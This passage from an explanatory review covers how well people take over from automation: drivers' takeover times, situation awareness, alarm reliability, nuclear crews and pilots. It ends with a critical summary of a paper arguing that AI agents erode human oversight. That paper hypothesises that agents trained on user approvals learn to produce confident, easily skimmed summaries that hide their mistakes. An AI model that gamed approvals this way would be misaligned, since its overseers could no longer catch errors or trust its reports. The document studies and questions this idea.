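| Time to resume control | Simulator | Tesla on the road |
|---|---|---|
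| Fastest | 1.97 s | 1.21 s |
| Median | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Slowest | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |

People were again faster on the road, by about 1.5 seconds, possibly because the danger was real. But the Tesla drivers also had extra driver training and more experience with driver assistance. They could take over by braking or pushing a stalk beside the wheel, while the simulator drivers had to find a button on a touchscreen. Eriksson and colleagues think these differences mattered less than the setting, but the experiment cannot separate their effects from that of the setting.

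They also argue that simulators get relative differences right, because response times in simulators and on the road had a correlation of 0.97. But they calculated it by sorting each set of times from fastest to slowest and pairing them in that order, which makes almost any two sets of similarly skewed times correlate strongly. The correlation therefore shows only that both settings produced many quick responses and a few very slow ones. Holding a phone, for example, could still slow people by different amounts in a simulator and on the road.

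### Why people take longer when they have longer

The simulator drivers in that comparison appear to be the same 26 people studied earlier, without time pressure, in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017). Each drove at 70 mph, once while monitoring the automation and once while reading. Every 30 to 45 seconds they were asked to take or give up control, and were to do so only when they felt it was safe. They took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to resume control, and their times were longer and more varied when they had been reading. According to *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* (Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues), the median driver takes 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure than with it, depending on what else the driver is doing.

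Surprise cannot explain these long times, because the requests came about once a minute or more. Zhang and colleagues draw on a distinction that the traffic psychologist Heikki Summala made for ordinary braking, between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they have reason to. A driver with time to spare has no reason to rush, and can check the mirrors and adjust the seat before taking the wheel.

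When Gold's drivers had 2 more seconds, they took 0.8 seconds longer to act and had 1.2 seconds more for the manoeuvre. But the delay does not keep growing at that rate as the time budget increases. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds produced average takeover times of 2.1, 3.0, 3.5 and 3.1 seconds. Two others, which compared budgets of about 4 and 7 seconds, found almost no increase in takeover time.

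People can also hurry only so much. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, Alexander Eriksson's doctoral thesis, describes an experiment in which drivers given 2 seconds' notice took 4.3 seconds on average to respond, so the typical response came too late. With 30 seconds' notice, the averages were 6.8 and 8.7 seconds.

Takeover time therefore depends on the test as well as on the driver. If drivers given 7 seconds to take over act after 3, a 3-second limit could still be too short, because with that limit some of them would act sooner but skip the mirror check. Drivers who take 9 seconds when given 30 may not need that long.

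In a thesis, Eriksson objects to using emergency experiments to design routine handovers, such as leaving a motorway. A car with a map can identify its exit well in advance, so giving the driver only a few seconds has no benefit. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*, Eriksson warns that a lead time as short as 7 seconds could make drivers swerve or brake harshly. Such reactions would be acceptable when avoiding a crash but would endanger others in ordinary traffic.

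If a request comes long before any visible reason for it, drivers may take it for a false alarm and not respond, according to a finding cited by Liang and colleagues. They favour time budgets that adapt to the driver and the situation.

### What the average hides

If a designer allows only enough time for the average driver, a large share of drivers will respond too late. Liang and colleagues list an experiment in which young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.79. To estimate the slowest times, we have to assume a shape for the distribution. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, is suitable because it has no negative times and, like the observed times, has a long tail of slow ones. With these figures, an ordinary bell curve would have 2 percent of drivers responding before the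 request.

The mean and standard deviation of the logarithms, μ and σ, follow from the two published figures:

σ² = ln(1 + (1.79/3.61)²) = 0.220, so σ = 0.469

μ = ln(3.61) − σ²/2 = 1.174

On a bell curve, 5 percent of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The slowest 5 percent of drivers therefore take longer than

exp(1.174 + 1.645 × 0.469) = 7.0 seconds

| Drivers | Takeover time |
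|---|---|
| Median | 3.2 s |
| Slowest 5% | more than 7.0 s |
| Slowest 1% | more than 9.6 s |
| Slowest 0.1% | more than 13.8 s |

The slowest driver in 20 takes about twice the average time. Older drivers in the same experiment averaged 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.84, and the slowest 5 percent of them would take more than 7.8 seconds.

With a 7-second budget, the share of drivers who would crash could be lower or higher than 5 percent. The experiment was not urgent, and many of the slow drivers would presumably have hurried if they had needed to. But the first input only begins the manoeuvre, so a driver who acts after 6.9 seconds is within the budget but has only 0.1 seconds left to steer around an obstacle.

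Conditions that increase the average response time also tend to make response times more variable. Across the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected, the mean and standard deviation had a correlation of 0.82. Using a phone is therefore likely to add more time to the slowest drivers' responses than to the average response.

The published averages probably understate the problem because they leave out people who never responded, as Zhang and colleagues point out. If 19 drivers respond after 3 seconds and the twentieth crashes without touching the controls, the average takeover time is still 3 seconds. A smooth curve also misses these cases. In the log-normal curve above, one driver in 100,000 takes more than 24 seconds, but a driver who has fallen asleep may not respond at all. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that their results cannot show what time budget is safe.

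### Events that people do not expect

People who have taken over once respond about a second faster the next time. This practice effect lowers the average of 2.72 seconds, because 92 of the 129 studies put the same people through more than one condition, often with several takeovers each. Gold and Bengler report in *Taking Over Control from Highly Automated Vehicles* that drivers were faster and better on their second encounter with a hazard even when it looked slightly different. An owner whose car asks for help once a year is more like a participant on the first trial, and would probably take longer than the average.

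Expecting a particular event also helps. In the few studies that compared expected and unexpected requests, drivers who could anticipate a request from its timing, the traffic or the weather responded about half a second sooner.

Long training does not remove this dependence on expectation. In an experiment published in 2013, Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that airlines regularly rehearse: an aerodynamic stall, wind shear near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced the emergencies both as presented in training and in circumstances that gave no hint of what was coming. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied greatly.

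The pilots knew the correct procedures, since they carried them out in the familiar version. Casner and colleagues concluded that routine training gives pilots plenty of practice in carrying out a response but little in recognising which emergency they face. An alarm that identifies the problem helps with that recognition, but operators have to work out the problem entirely by themselves when the alarm only signals that something needs attention, as the float alarm at the water treatment plant did.

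The pilots, like the participants in the laboratory studies, knew that something was likely to go wrong, so even the unexpected version cannot show how they would respond after years without an emergency.

### Alarms that are usually wrong

Gold's drivers had no reason to doubt the tone, since the experimenters had told them that the system was flawless. Many real alarms are less reliable, and people who learn that an alarm is often false may ignore it or look for other evidence before acting.

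In 1995 James Bliss and two colleagues had students work on a demanding task while alarms sounded. Depending on the group, 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were true. About nine in ten students roughly matched their response rate to that figure, answering around a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. Most of the others answered nearly all the alarms or nearly none. Matching is a poor strategy if ignoring a real alarm has serious consequences, because the students could not be sure the alarms they ignored were false.

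False alarms are hard to avoid when failures are rare, even with a very accurate detector. Suppose that 0.1 percent of hours contain a failure. An alarm sounds in 99 percent of those hours and, by mistake, in 1 percent of the hours without one. In 100,000 hours there are 100 hours with a failure, and the alarm sounds in 99 of them. It also sounds in 1 percent of the other 99,900 hours, which is 999 false alarms. The chance that a given alarm is true is

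99 / (99 + 999) = 0.09, or 9 percent

An operator who works 2,000 hours a year would hear about 22 alarms, of which 20 would be false. Detecting every failure would raise the share of true alarms only from 9.0 to 9.1 percent. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the alarm sounded by mistake in 0.1 percent of normal hours instead of 1 percent, half of all alarms would be true, and at 0.01 percent the share would be 91 percent. But raising the alarm's threshold to reduce false alarms also makes it miss more failures.

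In 2007 Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled 20 studies of imperfect automated aids and estimated that an aid which is right less than about 70 percent of the time leaves people worse off than no aid. The alarm in the example classifies 99 percent of hours correctly, well above that threshold, yet its operator hears ten false alarms for each true one. If people responded only as often as the alarms were true, they would ignore about ten in every eleven, including most of the real ones. The exact figure is a guess, because the students in Bliss's study heard alarms that were true much more often.

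Checking an alarm is usually better than ignoring it. If one alarm in eleven is real and comparing two flow meters takes 5 minutes, the operator spends about 55 minutes on checks for each failure found, which is a minor burden compared with an overflowing tank. Shutting the plant down at every alarm without checking would be a mistake the other ten times. It is therefore sensible to delay acting on an alarm with a poor record, provided the operator uses the time to check. A driver with 5 seconds to take over has no time to check, so takeover requests need to be right far more often than plant alarms.

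## How long it takes to understand the situation and regain steady control

The average driver steers or brakes about 2.7 seconds after a takeover request, but this does not show that the driver understands the situation. A driver who has only heard the tone knows to do something, and braking is a reasonable guess. To decide whether to change lanes instead, the driver must know where the other cars are and how fast they are moving. Drivers in Gold's study often began to act before they had looked in a mirror.

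*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) similarly reports that drivers with better situation awareness looked up and pressed the switch for manual driving sooner, but that awareness added little to predictions of takeover time beyond what another measure of the driver's state already provided. A short takeover time is therefore weak evidence that a driver understands the traffic.

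In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath timed some of the later steps with 60 drivers aged 20 to 76 in a simulator. Some drove by hand, some monitored an automated car, and others read or played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove. The manual drivers received a warning at the same points on the road, so the researchers could separate the delay caused by automation from the time any driver would need to respond.

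| Step | Time by which 90 percent of highly distracted drivers had done it |
|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3–4 s |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s |
| Automation switched off | 7–8 s |
| First looks at a mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 s |

The distracted drivers checked the mirror and speedometer up to 5 seconds later than the manual drivers. A driver already in control would therefore have taken more than half of the 12 to 15 seconds too. Drivers who had only been monitoring the automation were also slower than manual drivers, but by less. The simulated car could brake hard by itself to avoid a collision, so these drivers may have felt less pressure than those in Gold's study. Looking in the mirror is also only the first step in understanding what is behind the car.

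### Rebuilding a picture of the traffic

Lu and colleagues measured how much people know after watching traffic for a set time. They showed 34 people at an engineering university animated clips of a three-lane motorway, as seen from a car travelling at about 100 km/h. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and included four or six other cars. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a view of the road from above and marked whether each was slower than their own car, faster, or the same speed. Two groups saw the same final scenes after clips of different lengths, so the researchers could check that the results were not due to some scenes being harder than others.

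Participants needed only 3 seconds to get the lanes right. Their estimates of how many cars there were did not reliably improve after about 7 seconds, nor did their placement of the cars after about 12. Their judgements of relative speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds. Since no clip lasted longer than 20 seconds, the experiment cannot show when that improvement would stop.

Early in a clip, participants divided their attention about equally between the road ahead and the mirrors, but later they looked mostly at the road ahead. Lu and colleagues infer that people first locate the cars and then track individual ones. Speed takes longer to judge because people have to work it out from changes in position, and some cars in the clips were only 1.25 metres a second faster or slower than the participant's own. Such a car gains or loses about 9 metres in 7 seconds and 25 metres in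 20. Drivers would notice larger differences sooner, so the 20-second figure doesn't apply to judging speed in general.

Real drivers would probably need longer than the participants, who were already watching when each clip began, had no phone to put down and knew that they would have to rebuild the scene. But the task required more than driving usually does, because a driver can often ignore a distant car behind. "Levelling off" means only that longer clips brought no statistically significant improvement among the 32 people whose reconstructions the researchers could use. Participants were poor judges of their own readiness, since those who felt they had had too little time did not do significantly worse.

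Heavier traffic takes longer to understand. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2017), in *Modelling the dynamics of driver situation awareness in automated driving*, used the same data to fit a curve to participants' errors in the number of cars:

error after t seconds = a × e^(−bt) + c

Here a is the part of the error that looking eventually removes, b sets how fast it disappears, and c is the error that remains however long the person looks. With four cars, b was 0.82 and c was 0.018. With six, b was 0.33 and c was 0.072. Removing 95 percent of the removable error takes ln(20)/b, or 3.6 seconds for four cars and 9.1 seconds for six. The remaining error also rose, from about 2 percent of the cars to about 7 percent. Each curve is based on only six clip lengths, so these times are rough, but they suggest that a notice period suited to light traffic may be much too short for heavy traffic.

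In *Take over! A video-clip study* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2020), 32 people watched driving clips, some harmless and some in which the car ahead braked to a standstill. Cars in the neighbouring lanes sometimes blocked one or both ways around it. Participants first chose whether to go left, go right, brake or do nothing, and then reconstructed the scene.

The hazard made little difference to how well people rebuilt the scene, except after 1-second clips. When those ended, only 10 percent of participants were looking in the rear-view mirror if there was a hazard, compared with 48 percent if there was none. After clips of 3 to 9 seconds, participants chose correctly in 75 to 80 percent of the hazard clips. Watching for 9 seconds instead of 3 helped little, presumably because it became clear only at the end which lanes the other cars would block.

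Participants could also choose correctly without being able to report why. In clips where a car blocked the left lane and the right lane was free, they correctly chose to go right 90 times. In 31 percent of those cases, they did not place a car close by in the left lane when they rebuilt the scene afterwards. Some may have guessed. Others may have seen the car and used the information, then forgotten it before rebuilding the scene. Neither a good manoeuvre nor a poor reconstruction therefore proves whether the driver was aware of the traffic when deciding.

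People who judged the other cars' speeds more accurately also tended to make better decisions (the correlation between speed error and decision accuracy was −0.43), though this link did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance. Errors in counting and locating cars had almost no relation to decisions. If the link with speed holds up, judging speed matters most for choosing a manoeuvre and is also the part of awareness that takes longest to recover.

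In both experiments, the researchers set how long people looked at the scenes they had to rebuild, whereas Tan and Zhang (2022), in *The effects of takeover request lead time on drivers' situation awareness*, let people decide for themselves. Thirty participants played a mobile game while a simulated car approached a motorway exit, and they received between 6 and 60 seconds' notice to take over. When they pressed a key to take control, the simulation froze and they answered questions about the situation.

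Participants' awareness improved with longer notice until it levelled off at 16 to 30 seconds. They also waited longer before taking over when they had more time, and this delay kept growing up to 60 seconds. Some still took over before they understood the situation well enough, so people may not use the extra time to look around. The study was done online, where mistakes had no consequences, so drivers in a moving car might be more careful.

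### Looking for hazards that have not appeared yet

A driver who knows where every car is may still fail to anticipate a latent hazard, such as a pedestrian who could step out from behind a parked lorry. Researchers use eye tracking to record whether drivers look towards the place where the hazard could emerge.

*Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues, 2016) reports a simulator experiment in which drivers did another task inside the car for more than a minute and were told not to look at the road. A tone then signalled them to resume control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard appeared. Drivers who had been in control throughout detected nearly 40 percent more hazards than those given 4 seconds' notice. Drivers resuming control needed at least 8 seconds' notice to do as well.

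That threshold applies to the young drivers and stationary hazards in the experiment. Wright, Samuel and colleagues (2016), in *Experienced drivers are quicker to achieve situation awareness than inexperienced drivers*, report that experience shortens the time needed. A driver may need more than 8 seconds to anticipate what a moving cyclist or car will do.

In an experiment published in 2018 by Willem Vlakveld and colleagues, fifty people played a game on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself for most of a 45-minute trip. The car prompted them to take over as it approached each of eight latent hazards, some of which were moving. People with 4 seconds' notice looked at 29 percent of the hazards, and people with 6 seconds' notice looked at 47 percent. Nobody drove the whole route by hand, so the experiment can't show how many of the hazards an attentive driver would have looked at.

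Both experiments kept drivers' eyes away from the road or gave them a strong reason to look elsewhere. A driver who occasionally glances up already knows something about the traffic and may need less notice.

### Getting the steering steady

Drivers take time to get used to steering again even when they have nothing to avoid. In *Transition to manual: Driver behaviour when resuming control from a highly automated vehicle*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) studied 37 experienced drivers on a simulated motorway. On one drive, the automation switched off each time it had run for six minutes. On another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. The drivers then steered by hand for at least a minute before the automation could take over again.

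For the first 10 seconds after the automation switched off, drivers made few steering corrections and the car held its position in the lane. They then made many more corrections, and the car's position varied more. Steering and lane position settled after about 35 to 40 seconds on both drives. The early steadiness probably reflected a delay before drivers really resumed control, as Merat and colleagues suggest, during which the car would have continued roughly along the path the automation had left it on. An experimenter who stopped recording after 10 seconds would have concluded that the drivers were steady from the start.

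Drivers' attention to the road was steadier on the drive where the automation switched off on a schedule than on the drive where it switched off because they had been looking away. This could be because they expected the scheduled change or because they were less distracted when it came, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

The figure of 35 to 40 seconds is also less certain than its frequent use suggests. Merat and colleagues did not compare it with a similar minute of continuous manual driving, and judging by the printed statistics, their analysis of lane position over time apparently included only 20 drivers. A driver can also steer around an obstacle well before then, even though their steering is not yet as smooth as usual.

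If drivers mainly need time to prepare, longer notice should make them steadier. Pampel, Large and colleagues tested this with 16 drivers in *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*. A simulated car drove itself through a traffic jam at 40 mph and gave either 5 or 50 seconds' notice before handing over, and drivers could not take over before that time was up. The traffic cleared just before the handover, so they could speed up. On half of the drives, they had been playing Tetris.

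After 50 seconds' notice, drivers averaged 63.9 mph over the next minute, compared with 60.7 mph after 5 seconds' notice. The difference had shrunk by the end of the minute. Pampel and colleagues take the quicker return to motorway speed as a sign of better awareness, but they did not measure awareness directly. Drivers with 50 seconds to prepare may simply have decided in advance to accelerate. The researchers found no significant differences in how drivers scanned the road.

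Lane keeping over the whole minute did not differ significantly either. With 16 drivers, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but the result is consistent with people regaining smooth steering mainly by steering. If so, drivers would still have a period of unsteady control after the handover, even with a very early warning.

Unexpectedly, drivers' lane position took up to 25 seconds to settle after the short notice when they had not been playing Tetris, but showed no significant change over the minute when they had. The game may have kept drivers alert, or those without it may have been turning the wheel to try to switch off the automation. The result could also be chance, since a significant change in one condition but not the other does not show that the two conditions differ.

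### How far the car travels

At 28 metres a second, these delays correspond to long stretches of road.

| What the driver has achieved | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate input, on average | 2.72 s | 76 m |
| Estimate of the number of cars levels off | 7 s | 196 m |
| Looks for hidden hazards as well as a manual driver | 8 s | 224 m |
| Knowledge of car positions levels off | 12 s | 336 m |
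| Judgement of relative speeds, still improving | 20 s | 560 m |
| Steering settles | 35–40 s | 980–1,120 m |

The times come from different experiments, so the rows do not describe one driver's recovery. But they show why the notice a driver needs depends on the task. On a dry road, a car braking at 8 m/s² stops from this speed in 28²/(2 × 8) = 49 metres. A driver who takes the average time to respond and then brakes hard needs 76 + 49 = 125 metres. A driver who must compare the speeds of several cars before changing lanes could need several times that distance.

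A car can easily announce a motorway exit 560 metres ahead, but detecting a stationary obstacle at that distance is much harder. Long-range car radar typically reaches about 250 metres, which a car travelling at 28 metres a second covers in 9 seconds. For sudden obstacles, the car will therefore often have to start braking by itself or rely on a driver who understands only part of the situation. Slowing down also gives the driver more time to look around, because at 14 metres a second the car takes 20 seconds to travel 280 metres.

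Researchers usually recommend giving drivers less than 20 seconds to take over. Liang and colleagues collected recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds from 11 studies. In the ten that also reported takeover times, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended budget left another 6 seconds, for a total of 8.65 seconds, or 242 metres. However, in eight of those ten studies, researchers recommended the longest budget they had tested or an even longer one. The average recommendation therefore partly reflects which budgets they chose to test, and longer ones might have worked better.

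### Slower systems and harder diagnoses

None of these times apply directly to a power station or a water treatment plant, but the difference between seeing the current state and judging how fast it is changing probably does. At the plant, the tank went from 60 percent full towards overflowing in 20 minutes, an average rise of 2 percentage points a minute. Suppose the backup gauge shows whole percentage points. Each reading can be off by half a point, so the difference between two readings can be off by a full point. To know the rate to within 10 percent, the operator has to wait for a rise of 10 points, which takes 5 minutes. Experience can't shorten that wait, but a more precise gauge or a comparison of the flow meters would.

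The cause of a problem may also be much harder to find in a plant than on the road. A driver who looks up and sees a crashed car knows immediately why they need to take over, but a plant operator may face many alarms caused by one hidden fault. In a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann estimated the probability that a control-room crew would still not have diagnosed an abnormal event after a given time.

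| Time since the alarm | Chance that the crew has not diagnosed the event |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 100% |
| 10 minutes | 10% |
| 20 minutes | 1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.1% |
| 60 minutes | 0.01% |

If a second event occurs at almost the same time, Swain and Guttmann allow about ten more minutes to diagnose it. By these estimates, a crew with the eight minutes available at the water treatment plant would have more than a 10 percent chance of running out of time. But Swain and Guttmann had few measurements and relied largely on expert judgement. The smallest probabilities are especially uncertain, because confirming a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would take tens of thousands of trials.

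In a simulator study at Norway's Halden research centre, 14 licensed nuclear crews had to find and isolate a steam generator with a ruptured tube, which lets radioactive water leak out of the reactor's cooling circuit. In the simpler version, the crews took about 10 to 21 minutes, and one missed the 20-minute limit. In the harder version, a broken steam pipe complicated the diagnosis, and the radiation readings that normally indicate the leak were missing. The crews then took about 20 to 45 minutes, and seven of the 14 missed a 25-minute limit.

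The same crews did much worse when the usual evidence was missing, so their times depended heavily on what the instruments showed as well as on skill. The times also include working through procedures and closing valves, and the crews knew that a simulator session would contain a fault. More importantly, the study did not compare crews who had been supervising automation with crews who had been controlling the plant by hand, so it cannot show how much of the time comes from being out of the loop. It shows only that diagnosis can take tens of minutes. The closest comparison, the disputed experiment with computerised procedures, found no loss.

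Designers of nuclear plants deal with slow diagnosis partly by giving operators more time. A common rule, used in Germany and Britain, is that automatic systems should keep the reactor safe for the first 30 minutes of an accident without any action by the operators, so that they don't have to act before they understand the fault. A car on a motorway can't give its driver comparable time unless it can bring itself to a safe stop.

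### Which skills pilots keep

Recovery can also take longer if people have lost the skills it requires, as Bainbridge expected. Casner and three colleagues tested a version of this idea in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They had 16 airline pilots fly routine and non-routine scenarios in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation, graded their flying, and asked the pilots what they were thinking about.

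The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, though they said they seldom practised. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who reported more unrelated thoughts while using automation tended to do worse at these tasks.

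Manual control therefore seems to last better than Bainbridge feared, at least among working pilots, who still do some flying by hand. The mental skills a supervisor needs for diagnosis suffered more. A pilot can hold the aircraft level soon after the autopilot disconnects and still not know where it is or which instrument to trust.

Casner and colleagues tested each pilot at one point in their career, so they could not measure how much skill any had lost. Some may never have been good at navigating without a map display. Unrelated thoughts could also be either a cause or an effect of weaker skills. Pilots who follow the flight closely may keep their skills in practice, or pilots with weaker skills may find the flight harder to follow and stop paying attention. To find out, researchers would have to test the same pilots repeatedly over several years.

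## Supervision in everyday use: partly automated cars and AI agents

Most people in the driving experiments first used the automation on the day of the experiment. Owners of partly automated cars, which steer and control their own speed under the driver's supervision, use it on ordinary journeys for months. Software developers who hand work to AI agents have also become supervisors, though of work very different from driving.

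### Workload, glances and side tasks

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants, 19 of them on roads and 22 in simulators. Each study compared driving by hand with supervising partial automation. The differences below are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A positive number means more of the behaviour with the automation on.

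| Measure | Samples | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 26 | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Looking away from the road | 17 | +0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Side tasks, all samples | 10 | +0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| Side tasks, on roads | 7 | +0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |
| Side tasks, in simulators | 3 | +0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |

The increase in looking away is the most reliable of these results. It did not differ significantly between road and simulator studies, and Vasta and Biondi found no sign of publication bias in it. Some of the extra glances may be part of supervising the automation, since the instrument panel shows whether it is still on. But drivers also looked more at other places away from the road (0.40) and less at the road and mirrors (0.62). Looking around is not always a bad sign. In one simulator experiment, drivers with automation spent longer than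 manual drivers looking at cues to what the traffic ahead was about to do.

The evidence on side tasks, such as texting, is weaker. The overall increase in these tasks comes mostly from three simulator samples, and the less precise studies reported larger effects, which suggests that some null results were not published. In the road studies, the increase was small and could be zero, but it may be underestimated because in many of them a researcher was watching the driver or had restricted phone use.

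On average, drivers did not find supervising less demanding than driving, which counts against the underload account. Their own ratings leaned towards manual driving being harder (0.23, p = .093), but heart, brain and eye recordings showed no difference. Drivers also responded a little more slowly to a test signal while supervising (0.13, p = .019), but this is hard to interpret because people may respond slowly when they have either too much or too little to do.

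Vasta and Biondi offer an explanation under which the underload account could still hold. Drivers with too little to do may look around or pick up a phone until they feel busy enough, which would leave their average workload unchanged. This fits the extra glances, but it fits the ratings less well. If drivers use distractions to fill spare capacity, supervising should feel easiest when they have nothing else to do. In the 12 studies without a side task, drivers rated manual and partly automated driving about equally demanding (a difference of 0.06). In the five studies with a side task in both modes, drivers rated manual driving as clearly harder (a difference of 0.58). Automation may therefore free some capacity that drivers notice only when they have another use for it.

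The comparison does not rule out underload. Drivers without a set task may have found their own distractions, and the estimate for those 12 studies is imprecise. Many drives were also short. In an experiment by Saxby and colleagues, manual and automated drivers reported similar workloads when they drove for 10 or 30 minutes, but manual drivers reported a higher workload when they drove for 50 minutes.

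### Weeks and months in the same car

Drivers would be expected to disengage more as they get used to the automation, since after a month of faultless steering they might reasonably check the road less, or might become complacent. The studies that have followed drivers long enough to test this are small, and their results are mixed.

Vasta and Biondi's review includes several studies of drivers using partly automated cars. Ian Reagan and colleagues recorded ten drivers for four weeks. Overall, these drivers did no more side tasks with the automation on than with it off, but later in the trial they began to handle their phones more when it was on. Alexandria Noble and colleagues recorded 19 drivers for up to a year. With the automation on, these drivers looked away from the road more often and were more likely to browse on their phones, but they were not more likely to do visual side tasks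 in general.

Naomi Dunn and colleagues compared 30 drivers who owned their cars and were used to the automation with 120 drivers who had borrowed theirs. The owners did more visual and manual side tasks when the automation was on than when it was off, but the borrowers did not. Familiarity could explain the difference, but so could other differences between people who choose to buy such a car and people who agree to borrow one.

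*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes two month-long studies published in 2024 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. In the first, 29 people each drove a Volvo with one of three versions of its software. Two of the three groups were more likely to be distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. The third was distracted more than 30 percent of the time throughout the month, with no clear increase. With about ten people in each group, the researchers could not tell whether the software explained the difference.

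In the second study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla for a month. Abhirup Roy reported for Reuters that they drove more than 12,000 miles with the automation on and set off 3,858 attention warnings, roughly one every three miles. They usually responded by nudging the steering wheel, after about three seconds on average. According to IIHS, many quickly learned the timing of the reminders. The drivers got better at meeting the car's attention checks, but nudging the wheel does not show whether a driver has looked at the traffic.

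Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, followed 30 drivers for six to eight weeks and found that side tasks became more common over time. But drivers texted little in the first week and much more afterwards, which may account for the whole increase. They may have behaved more carefully until they got used to being recorded, in which case the increase reflects that adjustment more than growing trust in the automation.

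Other researchers have compared experienced users with beginners instead of following beginners as they gain experience. In road studies by Naujoks and colleagues and by Solís-Marcos and colleagues, both discussed by Vasta and Biondi, only experienced users spent more time on side tasks with the automation on. A third study, by Stapel and colleagues, found that only experienced users rated supervising as less demanding than driving. The underload account may therefore fit experienced users better than the average driver.

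Together, these studies make it likely that some drivers disengage more as they get used to the automation, but they do not show how many drivers do so or when the increase stops. Drivers may also fail to notice the change in themselves. In a simulator experiment at Macquarie University, people using automation rated their situation awareness higher than manual drivers did, yet travelled further before reacting to hazards (described in Downes, 2025, *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*).

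### Why everyday comparisons can mislead

Unlike participants in a laboratory experiment, drivers on ordinary journeys decide for themselves whether and when to use the automation. Their reasons for switching it on may also affect how much they look away.

Suppose a driver texts during 10 percent of minutes on motorways and 2 percent in town, whether or not the automation is on. The driver uses automation mostly on motorways, so 80 percent of the automated minutes are there, compared with 20 percent of the manual ones. The recordings will then show texting in

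0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 percent of automated minutes

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 percent of manual minutes

Texting appears more than twice as common with automation, even though the automation has not affected it. Comparing only motorway minutes would remove this difference, but not all differences like it. For instance, a driver may switch the automation on because they want to answer a message. The wish to text then leads to the use of automation, though the automation may still have made the driver willing to text.

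Cooper and colleagues reduced the problem by telling drivers which mode to use during part of their study. In those periods, according to Vasta and Biondi's table of results, manual side tasks were about equally common in the two modes, and more common in both than when drivers could choose the mode. This is a reason to be cautious about both kinds of evidence, because when drivers choose, the effect of automation is mixed with their reasons for using it, and when they follow instructions, they use it at times they otherwise wouldn't.

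Changes over a month have a similar weakness, because drivers get used to the car and the cameras as well as to the automation. A better study would lend the same model of car to a large group, disable the automation in a randomly chosen half of the cars, and record everyone for several months. None of the long studies described here did this.

### The argument about AI agents

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans a task and carries it out in steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser. Its user may have to approve some of those steps, stop the agent if it goes wrong and check the result.

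Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents make this supervision ineffective and gradually make people worse at it. They say people need to supervise an agent while it works, because nobody can test in advance everything a flexible agent might do, and checking only the final output misses some errors. But an agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than a person can read them, and the person is usually also doing their own work. After many requests for permission, users stop paying attention to what they are approving, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Users also get less practice at the work itself and become less able to judge it.

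The most original part of the argument is that training on users' approvals could make mistakes even harder for users to notice. Companies may use approvals as evidence that an agent has done well, and train later versions on them. If tired users approve whatever summaries look confident and are easy to skim, training will favour agents that write such summaries.

The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues reports no new data, and the evidence it cites is stronger for some steps in its argument than for others. It cites Bainbridge and Endsley and Kiris for the claim that supervisors lose skill and awareness. For the effects of AI, it cites an observational study of possible skill loss among doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies, and brain recordings that showed reduced connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither group was supervising an agent. People who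 hand over the writing of an essay may also show less brain activity because they are doing less, without having lost any ability.

Mitchell and colleagues' evidence that people struggle to stay engaged with agents includes blog posts and an anonymous Reddit post, which show that some users have the problem but not how many. The training loop is a hypothesis, as they acknowledge by calling it "potential". They cite research on parts of it, such as the finding that people prefer and trust models that agree with them, but no study that observed the whole loop.

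Their summary, that "oversight degrades the overseer", therefore goes further than the evidence. To test it, researchers would have to spend months following people who supervise agents and measure whether they catch fewer errors at the end than at the start. There is better support for the more modest claim that current agents give users more to check than users can realistically read. That would be a problem even if nobody's abilities declined.

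One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. The first point is sound, but whether people adapt depends on how they behave, and there is now some evidence on that.

### How developers check an agent's work

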